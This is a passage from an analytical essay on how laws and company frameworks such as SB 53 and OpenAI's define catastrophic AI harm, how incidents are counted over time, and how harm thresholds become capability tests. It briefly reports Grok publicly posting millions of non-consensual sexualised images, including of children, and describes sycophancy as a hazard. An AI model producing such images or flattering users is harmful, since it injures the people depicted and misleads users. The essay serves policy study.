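The sixty injuries exceed SB 53's cut-off of 50 but don't meet the reviewers' definition, which requires thousands of casualties if fewer than 100 people die. The lost output exceeds the reviewers' cut-off for economic impact but doesn't count under SB 53, which limits economic harm to damage to or loss of property. Neither definition is stricter for both harms, so an agency that replaced SB 53's wording with the reviewers' would start counting the lost output but stop counting the injuries.

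None of the events comes close to meeting OpenAI's 2025 definition. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at 200 billion, the number of deaths would have to be about 7 times as high, the number of injuries 33 times and the lost output 67 times.

OpenAI's other definition, in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses the phrase "property damages or losses". The $3 billion in lost output falls under this definition if "property" applies only to "damages", but not if it also applies to "losses".

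### Deaths or injuries

The case for counting only deaths is that a death is usually easy to verify and means the same thing everywhere, while the seriousness of an injury is a matter of judgement. Conflict researchers use battle deaths partly for this reason. But the number of deaths also depends on factors unrelated to the AI system. The same chemical attack might kill 20 people near a large hospital and 80 in a remote town. A threshold of 50 deaths would count only the second attack, even though the model gave the attackers identical help in both cases.

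A drafter who includes injuries has to decide how much to count them relative to deaths. Under SB 53 and OpenAI's 2025 definition, a serious or grave injury counts the same as a death. The UK scale treats about 100 deaths as comparable to thousands of casualties, or roughly 20 or more casualties per death. Part of that gap may arise because "casualties" can include people with minor injuries. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 900 would be far above SB 53's cut-off of 50 but still below the UK band.

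Money raises the same problem of weights. Dividing a definition's money cut-off by its cut-off for people gives the financial loss it equates with one victim. This is $20 million per death or serious injury for SB 53 and $10 million per death for the reviewers. If "thousands" again means 2,000, and "billions" means 2 billion, it is about $1 million for Clymer and colleagues and about $100 million for OpenAI in 2025. The drafters probably never meant to set such rates, but a hundredfold difference affects which events count. A cyberattack that caused $90 billion of damage and killed nobody would be far above the money cut-off of Clymer and colleagues but below OpenAI's.

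Stating the rate openly would also let drafters combine the two cut-offs, which SB 53 does not allow. A rule could express each harm as a fraction of its cut-off and add the fractions. The earlier incident, with 45 injured people and $900 million of destroyed property, would score 0.9 for each harm, or 1.8 in total, and would count because the total is above 1. However, legislators would have to publicly defend what SB 53 implies but does not state, that 50 seriously injured people equal $1 billion.

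### Property damage or wider economic loss

Repair bills, insurance claims and bank records document property damage. Lost output has no such records, because it is the difference between what was produced and what would have been produced otherwise. For example, a cyberattack might stop factories for a week, so that they fail to make $3 billion worth of goods. If they make up half of that by working overtime the next month, their loss is $1.5 billion. If rival firms also sell an extra $800 million of goods in the meantime, the loss to the economy as a whole is $700 million. The attack is above a $1 billion cut-off by the first two measures and below it by the third. A threshold based on economic loss therefore needs to specify whose loss counts and over what period.

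But excluding such losses could leave out much of the damage from cyberattacks, one of the few kinds of conduct that SB 53 names, because that damage comes from stopped work rather than broken or stolen property. SB 53 does include intangible property, so a lawyer could argue that destroyed data or unusable software should count. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis also lists an exclusion for loss in the value of equity. That exclusion is sensible because share prices move on rumour. Without it, a developer whose market value fell by $5 billion after an embarrassing news story might have to treat the loss as a catastrophe.

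A compromise is to count property damage and a narrow class of economic losses that firms already record, such as the cost of restoring systems and income lost while essential services are down. This would let two accountants reach similar figures, but it would cover the attack on the factories only if the law listed factories as essential.

### Absolute numbers or shares of a population

All the cut-offs in the table are absolute, but conflict researchers have debated setting them relative to population. Sambanis gives the example of a conflict that kills 500 people in a country of 500,000. The Correlates of War cut-off of 1,000 deaths would exclude it, although one in every thousand inhabitants has died. In a country of 300 million, the same share would be 300,000 people.

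A relative cut-off reflects how well a community can absorb a loss. If an AI agent disrupted the water treatment in a town of 2,000 people and seriously injured 45 of them (more than 2%), the local clinic would be overwhelmed, but the incident would still fall below SB 53's cut-off. A loss of $1 billion is small for the United States but could be half the annual output of a small island state.

A relative cut-off alone leads to results few people would accept. If the rule required one death per thousand inhabitants, an attack in a country of 300 million could kill 200,000 people without meeting it. It is also unclear which population to use when people use a model worldwide, so a developer could argue for the largest plausible population to keep a harm below the cut-off, and a victim's lawyer could argue for the smallest.

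For AI, harm can also be measured relative to the number of people who use the system. Popular AI systems reach an absolute cut-off more easily than others, much as populous countries reach 1,000 battle deaths more easily than small ones. A chatbot with 500 million users would exceed a cut-off of 50 serious injuries if it injured about one user in ten million, provided the injuries were part of the same incident. A specialist medical system that seriously injured 40 of its 2,000 patients would fall below that cut-off, although using it was about 200,000 times as dangerous. The absolute number better measures how much harm society has suffered, while the rate better indicates how dangerous the system is, and so what might happen if its developer sold it more widely.

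The simplest solution is to keep the absolute cut-off and add a relative one as an alternative, for example "more than 50 people, or more than 1% of the residents of any municipality". This would cover the water incident as well as everything SB 53 now covers. The relative cut-off also needs a minimum number of victims, since otherwise one injury in a village of 80 people would qualify as a catastrophe.

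### A single number or a range

SB 53 has an exact cut-off, while OpenAI's 2025 definition uses only orders of magnitude. Each suits its purpose fairly well. OpenAI's staff use theirs to judge how bad a hypothetical attack could be, and no forecaster can distinguish an attack that would kill 1,900 people from one that would kill 2,100. An exact number would make the forecast look more precise than it is. A statute, however, needs an exact number because companies need legal certainty.

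Vague terms cause trouble when a company applies its own definition to a borderline case. "Thousands of people" clearly includes 5,000 and excludes 500, but the company has to decide whether it includes 1,200, and deciding that it does would mean delaying a product. The company can limit this discretion by writing down in advance that any plausible estimate above 1,000 counts.

Exact cut-offs are hard to apply when the facts are uncertain. If early casualty estimates are accurate only to within a factor of two, any incident with an estimate between 25 and 100 could fall on either side of a cut-off of 50. A drafter should therefore specify whether to use the best estimate, the highest credible estimate or the number confirmed by a certain date. The highest credible estimate makes sense for warnings, because a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed catastrophe, but the confirmed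 number is fairer for penalties.

Bands like those in the UK scale allow graded responses, but they are easy to misuse outside their original scale. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind safety case defined severe harm as "100–1000 deaths" in the main text of their paper. Read literally, this excludes an incident with 5,000 deaths. The upper limit makes sense in the UK scale if there is a higher band, but the reviewers' definition has none. In an appendix, they put the figure at more than 100 deaths, which is surely what they meant.

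### Harms that resist counting

Some serious harms have no natural unit of measurement. Chin includes loss of autonomy among the harms AI could cause, and lists gradual loss of control and geopolitical risk alongside more familiar dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. For some of these, the definition of catastrophic risk has a second criterion with no numerical threshold, "severe disruption to the social and political global order".

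The EU's code takes a similar approach. According to Chin, it names four types of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also gives criteria to help developers decide which other risks to consider, such as how quickly the harm spreads, whether it sets off further harms and whether anyone can reverse it. These criteria can cover an attack on an election, which SB 53 omits unless it also kills people or destroys property, but they leave developers much less certain about what the rule covers.

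Drafters sometimes try to regain that certainty by counting a proxy, such as the number of people reached. Suppose an AI-run influence campaign reaches two million voters and changes the votes of 0.5% of them. Those 10,000 votes could decide an election with a margin of 8,000 but not one with a margin of 400,000. The campaign reaches the same number of people in both cases, so a cut-off based on that number measures the campaign's size rather than its harm. It can still help people decide which campaigns to investigate, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of severity.

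Feakins and colleagues object to AI developers using severity to decide which dangers to study at all. In established safety engineering, a hazard is any potential source of harm, and engineers identify hazards first, then assess how likely and how severe the harm would be. Some AI safety cases instead start with catastrophe and leave out lesser harms. Feakins and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which can reinforce bias or cause psychological harm. They also ask whether a flaw such as a badly specified goal counts as a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who would decide that.

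The objection is strong where the same flaw can cause both small and large harms, because engineers who ignore the small harms lose the chance to study the flaw when it does little damage. It is a weaker argument against legal cut-offs, since a regulator can't require every developer to fully analyze every conceivable harm. A company can answer most of the objection by listing hazards without any cut-off and applying the harm threshold only when it decides how much effort to put into each one.

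For harms that can't be counted, such as a disrupted election, who decides whether the harm was severe matters more than how the definition is worded. If the definition doesn't name a person or body to decide, the developer will do so by default, since its staff will usually be the first to know what happened. A drafter who can't supply a number should therefore name the decision-maker, set a deadline and require written reasons, so that later decisions can follow earlier ones.

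## Choosing the unit of counting and the time window

A cut-off of 50 deaths can only be applied once someone decides which deaths to add together. If an attack kills 60 people in an afternoon, every rule gives the same total. But 60 deaths over a year in connection with one AI system may count as one catastrophe or as 60 accidents, depending on the time window and on the unit of counting, which is the incident, cause, system or year over which a rule adds up harm. Conflict researchers face the same choice with most civil wars, because the fighting typically stops and starts.

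### Annual and cumulative rules

An annual rule requires a minimum number of deaths within one year, while a cumulative rule adds up deaths over the whole conflict. In an example from Sambanis, fighting kills 600 people in the first year, almost nobody in the next three years and 600 more in the fifth. With a cut-off of 1,000 deaths, this could be one civil war under a cumulative rule. Under the annual rule that Gleditsch and colleagues used, it is two separate episodes of violence below the level of war.

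The annual rule can also count one long conflict as several wars if its yearly deaths fall below the cut-off and then rise above it again. Under the cumulative rule, almost any conflict will reach the cut-off if it lasts long enough. For example, a terrorist campaign that kills 25 people a year would count as a civil war after 40 years.

Fearon and Laitin tried to fix this by requiring an average of at least 100 deaths a year as well as 1,000 in total. Sambanis points out that this rule counts a conflict with 1,000 deaths over ten years but not one with 900 deaths over nine years, although both average 100 deaths a year. The average also doesn't show when the deaths happened. A conflict that killed 5,000 people in its first year and almost nobody afterwards would still meet the 100-a-year requirement after 50 years.

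Sambanis's remedy is a three-year window. A war starts in the first year with at least 500 deaths (he gives the minimum as a range, 500 to 1,000). A first year with fewer deaths can still count as the start if the total reaches 1,000 within the next three years. The war is over if any three-year period has fewer than 500 deaths.

This works well for slow conflicts. Neither the 25-death campaign nor the conflicts with 100 deaths a year come close to 1,000 deaths within the window, so none of them counts as a war, however long it lasts. The rule is less clear for the conflict with two bursts of 600 deaths. Its literal wording counts the conflict as two wars, because each burst exceeds 500 deaths and the quiet years between them end the first war. But earlier in the same paper, Sambanis describes the rule as requiring more than 1,000 deaths within three years of the start, which would make neither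 burst a war. The same 1,200 deaths can therefore count as one war, two wars or none, depending on the definition.

A three-year window also requires more data than a cumulative rule, because it needs a death toll for every year rather than one per conflict. Sambanis says that annual figures are hard to find. He calls the choice of three years arbitrary and mentions five as a more lenient alternative. Even with his own rules, he marked 20 of his 145 wars as ambiguous.

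### How the rule moves the start date

A rule for adding up deaths also affects when a war seems to have begun. The table shows an invented conflict that steadily worsens and, for each year of fighting, the country's economic growth in the previous year.

| Year of fighting | Deaths | Economic growth in the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 3% |
| Second | 300 | 1% |
| Third | 700 | −2% |
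| Fourth | 1,200 | −6% |

A researcher who dates the war from its first deaths would put its start in the first year, after healthy growth. One who waits until total deaths pass 1,000 would put it in the third year, after a mild recession. One who requires 1,000 deaths in a single year would put it in the fourth, after a severe recession. Statistical models like Sambanis's compare each war's start with conditions in the previous year, so under the annual rule recession would appear to lead to war, though in this example the fighting may well have caused the recession. Sambanis warns that shifting a start date by two or three years is enough to affect results in this way.

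Real disagreements can be much larger. Fearon and Laitin list a civil war in north-east India from 1952 onwards. Sambanis found no evidence of many deaths a year there between 1952 and 1961, and argued that anyone who combines the region's rebellions into one war should date it from the 1980s, when violence escalated in several states.

Moving the start date by a few months could matter as much for AI as moving it by several years does for a war, because developers update their models and safeguards often. An investigator who asks what changed just before an incident will look at a different model version if the start date moves from January to November.

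### The single-incident condition

*California SB 53* (2025) limits catastrophic risk to harm "arising from a single incident", and legislators removed the wording on a scheme or course of conduct. It would therefore be hard to argue that a series of linked harms should count together.

There are good reasons for a single-incident condition. A company usually knows when an explosion or a cyberattack happened, so it knows when its 15 days to report began. If small harms could add up to a reportable total, the company would have to keep a running tally, and lawyers could argue about when it "discovered" that the total had passed 50. The condition also protects makers of popular products from having to report a catastrophe merely because many unrelated things went wrong.

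A death threshold still needs a time window. If a chemical release kills 45 people in a week and eight more die of their injuries over the following year, someone has to decide whether the late deaths count. A drafter can settle this with a phrase such as "deaths within 12 months of the incident".

### Harms made of many small cases

In late December 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, often real women and children. Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the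 total, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images. Its researchers classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images posted from 29 December to 8 January as sexualised, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. They then applied that proportion to an estimated total of 4.6 million images. Their count is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for that figure.

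These estimates are good evidence of how many sexualised images Grok published, but not of how many people it harmed. One person can appear in many images. Conger and colleagues mention a deepfake website that hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, about 11 per person. The Center also classified images by what they showed, such as underwear or a sexual pose, and not by whether the person had consented. Many people clearly had not. But the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all three million images non-consensual, which the Center's method can't establish.

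The other case is distress among people who use ChatGPT. The estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company also estimated there that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, though some people belong to both groups. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so the percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. (Gomez and colleagues describe the smaller figure as including suicidal thinking, but OpenAI reported that separately.)

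False alarms could make up much of the smaller figure. If 0.05% of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system detected 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, it would flag 0.07% of users, and more than two-fifths of those flags would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to accept some false positives to detect enough real cases.

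The weekly figures also can't be added up to get a yearly total. That total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, but about 29 million if they were different people each week.

Most importantly, the figures don't show what ChatGPT caused. OpenAI notes that such symptoms exist in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are psychotic or suicidal. The chatbot may have made some of them worse and helped others. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or follow the same people over time. OpenAI estimates that a model update reduced unsatisfactory replies in these conversations by 65%, but it doesn't say how common such replies were.

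Neither case would meet SB 53's definition even if the act allowed people to add incidents together, because the act doesn't cover privacy violations and its list of conduct doesn't include conversations that worsen a user's mental health. Any law that did cover these harms would need a rule for which incidents to count together.

### Ways of grouping small harms

Counting each event separately is the simplest rule, and it works for explosions and most cyberattacks. It is ambiguous for Grok, where the event could be each image, each user's requests or xAI's decision to offer the feature. The OECD's incident monitor treats the whole episode as one incident. That is sensible for a public record, but a company trying to avoid a duty to report could argue that there were millions of small incidents.

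The EU groups some incidents by cause under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to report major computer failures. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) treats smaller incidents as one major incident if at least two happen within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and together they meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt. The Commission reasons that repeated small failures with a similar cause can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

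For example, a bank with two million clients might have two outages of a critical service, three months apart, because of the same software fault. One affects 60,000 clients and costs 55,000 euros, and the other affects 50,000 clients and costs 60,000 euros. If they meet none of the other criteria, neither is major alone. Together they affect 110,000 clients and cost 115,000 euros, which exceeds the cut-offs of 100,000 clients and 100,000 euros, so the bank has to report them. However, if all 50,000 clients in the second outage were also affected by the first, only 60,000 different clients were affected, and the regulation has no provision on whether to count them twice. A second EU regulation, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, uses the same six-month rule but allows firms to combine incidents only for financial loss. This avoids the double-counting problem because losses from separate incidents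 can be added even when the same clients are affected.

The main objection to grouping harms by cause is that a cause can be defined as broadly or as narrowly as someone wants. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of medicine to one user and encourages another to commit suicide, an engineer could describe two faults or a single one, "inadequate safety training". A cause as broad as "the use of AI" would cover every case. Gomez and colleagues distinguish technical causes, shared capabilities and shared contexts, with different time windows, but a shared context can still be very broad. A stricter test would group harms only if one specific repair could have prevented all of them. Investigators may also need months to find the cause, which is presumably why the DORA rule refers to the *apparent* cause.

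A rolling window avoids disputes about causes by adding up every harm linked to a system within a set period, such as any 90 days. But it can add unrelated harms together, and this gets worse as the window gets longer. Suppose a popular AI system plays some part in unrelated accidents that kill one user every five days on average. Over 90 days, the expected total is 18 deaths, and the actual total would almost never exceed 50 by chance. Over a year, the expected total is 73, and the actual total would exceed 50 nearly every year. With a yearly window, these separate accidents would therefore be counted as a catastrophe nearly every year. Sambanis objected to something similar when researchers combined India's rebellions, because they often treat overlapping rebellions in other countries as separate wars.

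Counting by calendar year can also split a single episode in two. If 30 people die in December and 30 in January, neither year has more than 50 deaths. The surge in Grok's images began on 31 December, so a calendar-year count would divide it between two years.

Monitoring a rate for abnormal changes, as Gomez and colleagues propose, is the best fit for harms that never stop. Sambanis considered a related approach for wars, recording the level of violence in each country every year and identifying wars partly by spikes. This method would have easily detected the Grok episode, because Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the surge and 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold increase.

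A count of generated images includes harmless ones, and a rate can fall because the harm has moved elsewhere. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found that 53% of 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By mid-January the share was below 10%, according to *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026), but Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images. Someone monitoring only posts on X would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

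Changes in measurement can also look like changes in harm. If OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, that would imply 240,000 more people a week, but a slightly less accurate detector could produce the same rise. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Gomez and colleagues recognise that reliable baselines need more data than anyone has collected, and that without agreed definitions developers will in effect set their own. For rare harms, the rate may never be informative enough to distinguish a real change from chance. With a long-run average of two deaths a year, five or more deaths would occur by chance in about one year in 19.

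A rate that starts high and stays there doesn't trigger anything, even if the product was harmful from release. Officials who use this rule therefore need to judge separately whether the baseline is acceptable.

### Three dates under five rules

Suppose the cut-off is more than 50 deaths, and investigators link one AI system to 20 deaths on 10 January, 20 on 5 April and 20 in November. The total is 60, but the cut-off is exceeded only if the rule counts all three groups of deaths as one episode.

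| Rule | Largest total | Episodes above the cut-off | Start, from the first death | Start, from passing the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single incident | 20 | None | None | None |
| Any 90 days | 40 | None | None | None |
| Calendar year | 60 | One | 10 January | November |
| Shared cause, no time limit | 60 if all three share a cause | One | 10 January | November |
| Shared cause, within six months | 40 | None | None | None |

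The 90-day window groups the January and April deaths, which are 85 days apart in an ordinary year, but leaves out the November deaths. DORA's six-month limit produces the same grouping, even if a single fault caused all 60 deaths. Without a time limit, the shared-cause rule counts all 60 deaths as one episode, but only if they have the same cause. If the April deaths had a different cause, the largest group would again be 40 deaths, this time from January and November.

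The calendar-year result depends on where the deaths happen to fall relative to 1 January. If the April deaths had come first, followed by those in November and the following January, the first year would have had 40 deaths and the second 20, and neither would have exceeded the cut-off. A rolling 12-month window would count all 60 in either case.

The two start dates would also lead investigators to different explanations. If the developer had weakened a safeguard in October, an analyst who dated the episode from November might take that change for the cause, although 40 people had already died. The date of the first death is usually better for research into causes. The date when the total passes the cut-off is fairer for reporting deadlines, because the developer had no duty to report before then. An incident record should therefore include both, along with the date of each harm.

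A law that aims to catch repeated failures could reasonably set its threshold at "more than 50 deaths from one incident, or from the same apparent cause within any 12 months". This rule would cover the three-date example if the cause was the same, and requiring a shared cause would exclude most unrelated accidents. The 12-month window is as arbitrary as Sambanis's three years, and developers would have to keep dated records of much smaller harms to apply the rule.

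A threshold of more than 50 deaths in any 12 months would miss a fault that steadily killed 40 people a year, even after it had killed 400 people over ten years. A monitor that checked only for changes in the death rate would also miss it. To catch such a fault, officials would also need to review the cumulative deaths from each cause every few years, without treating a large total as proof of a catastrophe.

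## Turning a harm threshold into capability thresholds and tests

A company deciding whether to release a model can't count victims of harm that hasn't happened yet, so it has to work backwards from the harm it wants to prevent to something it can test before release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI defines severe harm, chooses which dangers to track, develops threat models, sets capability thresholds, tests models against them and then applies safeguards. A danger left out at one step is seldom added at a later one.

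### Which dangers get a test

OpenAI routinely tests for a danger and prepares safeguards in advance only if the danger meets all five criteria in the table. Meta had already published similar criteria, which OpenAI says partly informed its own. The examples are invented.

| Criterion | What staff must show | A harm that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from AI to severe harm | Growing reliance on AI advice that slightly weakens many institutions |
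| Measurable | A test of ability that closely tracks the potential for harm | Manipulation of voters, where nobody can tell whether it changed the result |
| Severe | A threat model that reaches the company's cut-off | A cyberattack that costs $50 billion |
| Net new | An outcome that the tools of about 2021 could not produce | A scam that a person could have written as cheaply in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot feasibly remedy | Anxiety that builds up over years of chatbot use but responds to treatment |

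Slow, spread-out harm tends to fail several criteria. It rarely has one clear path, researchers struggle to distinguish it from harm with other causes, and it leaves time for remedies, even if nobody may ever provide them. Requiring all five criteria also compounds mistakes. If staff judged each criterion correctly 90% of the time for dangers that deserved tracking, and their errors were independent, they would track only 59% of those dangers.

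A risk can meet a framework's death threshold and still fail another of its criteria. A nuclear weapon could kill far more people than OpenAI's threshold requires, but in April 2025 the company moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research list, partly because it can't fully study them without classified information. Lacking that information is a fair reason not to claim a reliable test, but the decision depended more on OpenAI's ability to measure these risks than on how many people they might kill.

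OpenAI counts an outcome as "net new" even if similar outcomes have occurred before, as long as it was previously impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. A fraud that has become ten times cheaper could therefore qualify. Whether ordinary crime counts as net new depends on how specifically staff describe it.

### The removal of persuasion

In the same update, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that people could use a model to manipulate others on a large scale. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion didn't fit the criteria of a framework limited to severe harm. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

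*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said it ignored the greater danger to children and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as their models came close to posing them. A safety researcher outside OpenAI anonymously defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than a chemical attack.

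The defender has a point about the harm, but the ability to persuade can be tested. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts people's opinions, and Goldman and Kahn mention experiments in which chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. The same experiments show why a high score isn't proof of danger. They don't link changed opinions to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff would not need that link if the harm threshold counted a disrupted election as a severe harm in itself, so the definition is probably a large part of why persuasion was removed. OpenAI doesn't say which of its five criteria persuasion fails.

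EU law led OpenAI to put manipulation back on its list of risks in May 2026, as "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks named in the EU's code of practice. But the law did not provide a test for it, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* grades the other three risks in tiers but has no tiers for manipulation.

### A full example from cybersecurity

OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" ability in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. A model reaches this level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives enough detail to follow the later steps.

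The threat model covers sustained campaigns aimed at espionage, coercion, disruption or large financial losses. It treats "conventional cyber abuse", such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware, as a separate and lesser problem. Each of these crimes is small, but 500,000 successful scams averaging $2,000 would cost $1 billion. Reaching $200 billion would take 100 million such scams, so leaving them out is defensible under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but much less so under a $1 billion cut-off. Meta's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), does list "widespread economic damage" from large-scale fraud and scams among the outcomes it must prevent.

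To decide what to test, OpenAI analysed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. It found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to increase the damage or avoid discovery. The company doesn't name the incidents, so outsiders can't check the analysis. Past attacks may also be a poor guide to what AI makes possible. Attackers who could run a million mediocre attacks at once might do as much damage without any advanced exploits.

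OpenAI matched each skill with a benchmark, and each benchmark covers less than the skill:

- Professional capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a prepared system, test exploitation. They use scripted attack paths and don't require the model to plan a campaign.
- CVE-Bench tests whether the model can consistently find and exploit real flaws, but only in web applications.
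- The Cyber Range tests whole operations in a simulated network, which has no defenders who would respond as those of a hardened target would.

GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so one with a 5% chance per attempt would pass 56% of the time. This rule suits a safety test because attackers can also try repeatedly, but it doesn't measure consistency. CVE-Bench does measure consistency, and there the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. That gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance, yet OpenAI had judged the old model too inconsistent for High. The Cyber Range results are better evidence of a difference between the models.

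Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in another test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI concluded only that it couldn't rule out High ability, and applied the safeguards as a precaution. This precaution corrects for some of the tests' weaknesses, but only for models that do well on them. OpenAI considers excelling on all three benchmarks necessary for High, so a model that was very good at attacking operating systems but poor at attacking web applications could be rated too low.

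The safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring, action against suspicious accounts and identity checks for some users. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts, and 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI decided that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It published no estimate of the remaining chance of severe harm, so outsiders cannot compare that chance with the original harm threshold.

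### One set of capability thresholds for two levels of harm

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower harm threshold than its older *Preparedness Framework*. Yet for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, the upper two of the newer document's three tiers repeat the older one's "High" and "Critical" wording almost exactly. A model should need less ability to help someone kill 51 people than to help them kill 2,000, so one might expect the lower harm threshold to come with lower capability thresholds.

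This could be justified if any model able to cause the smaller harm could also cause the larger one. That is plausible for an engineered pathogen, which may spread far beyond its first victims, but less so for cyberattacks, because causing $1 billion of damage is surely much easier than causing $200 billion. Staff more likely kept the thresholds because they already knew how to test for them.

Deriving a capability threshold from a harm threshold requires a probability as well as an amount of harm. Suppose a company accepts at most a 1% chance a year that its model will enable a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion. Suppose also that fifty groups will attempt such an attack, and that each must complete three steps, with a 5% chance of success at each step without the model. Each group then has a 0.0125% chance of succeeding without the model, and the model may add no more than about 0.02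 percentage points to it. The model reaches that limit when it raises the chance of success at each step from 5% to about 7%.

Now suppose the cut-off is $200 billion and only five groups have the resources to do that much damage. The company could then allow the model to raise the chance at each step to about 13%. The capability threshold depends on the harm threshold because a higher cut-off leaves fewer attackers who could reach it.

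These inputs are invented, and real estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But even a rough calculation would show that testers should measure how much a model improves attackers' chances at each step. It would also let critics dispute a particular assumption, such as the number of groups, instead of arguing about what "reasonably hardened" means.

### How company frameworks scored

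Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One or two researchers proposed scores from 0 to 100%, and two others reviewed them. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

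The scores for defining risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, were worse. Meta led with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, while almost all the others scored below 10%. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, which the calculation above requires. OpenAI, for example, says how large a severe harm is but not the highest probability of one it would accept. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for risk indicators such as model capabilities, often because they used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful.

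The frameworks also differed in whether they tied capability thresholds to a stated level of harm. OpenAI's did so in principle, and xAI gave figures of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but only for misuse. Meta described catastrophic outcomes in words. Google DeepMind associated its thresholds with a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither the risk nor the harm. It also set no acceptance criteria for models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's framework scored highest overall, although it did poorly on risk tolerance.

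Stelling and colleagues judged whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. They took their criteria from an earlier paper led by a member of their team. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, a connection they disclose. They publish their reasons for every score. The low scores for risk tolerance are hard to attribute to bias, since anyone can check whether a framework states a probability.

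Some of these documents have changed. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which they scored, with version 3, so Anthropic's scores don't describe its current policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, but OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds to classify its Astra model in September. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. This helps with dangers that arise before release, but it doesn't replace the need to specify a level of harm.

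OpenAI also has not yet shown publicly how it applies its newer tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published no tier ratings for the major models it released between May and mid-September. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and that the *Preparedness Framework* remained its foundation. But that document has no overall assessment of loss of control, so readers can't infer the missing ratings from it.

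### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

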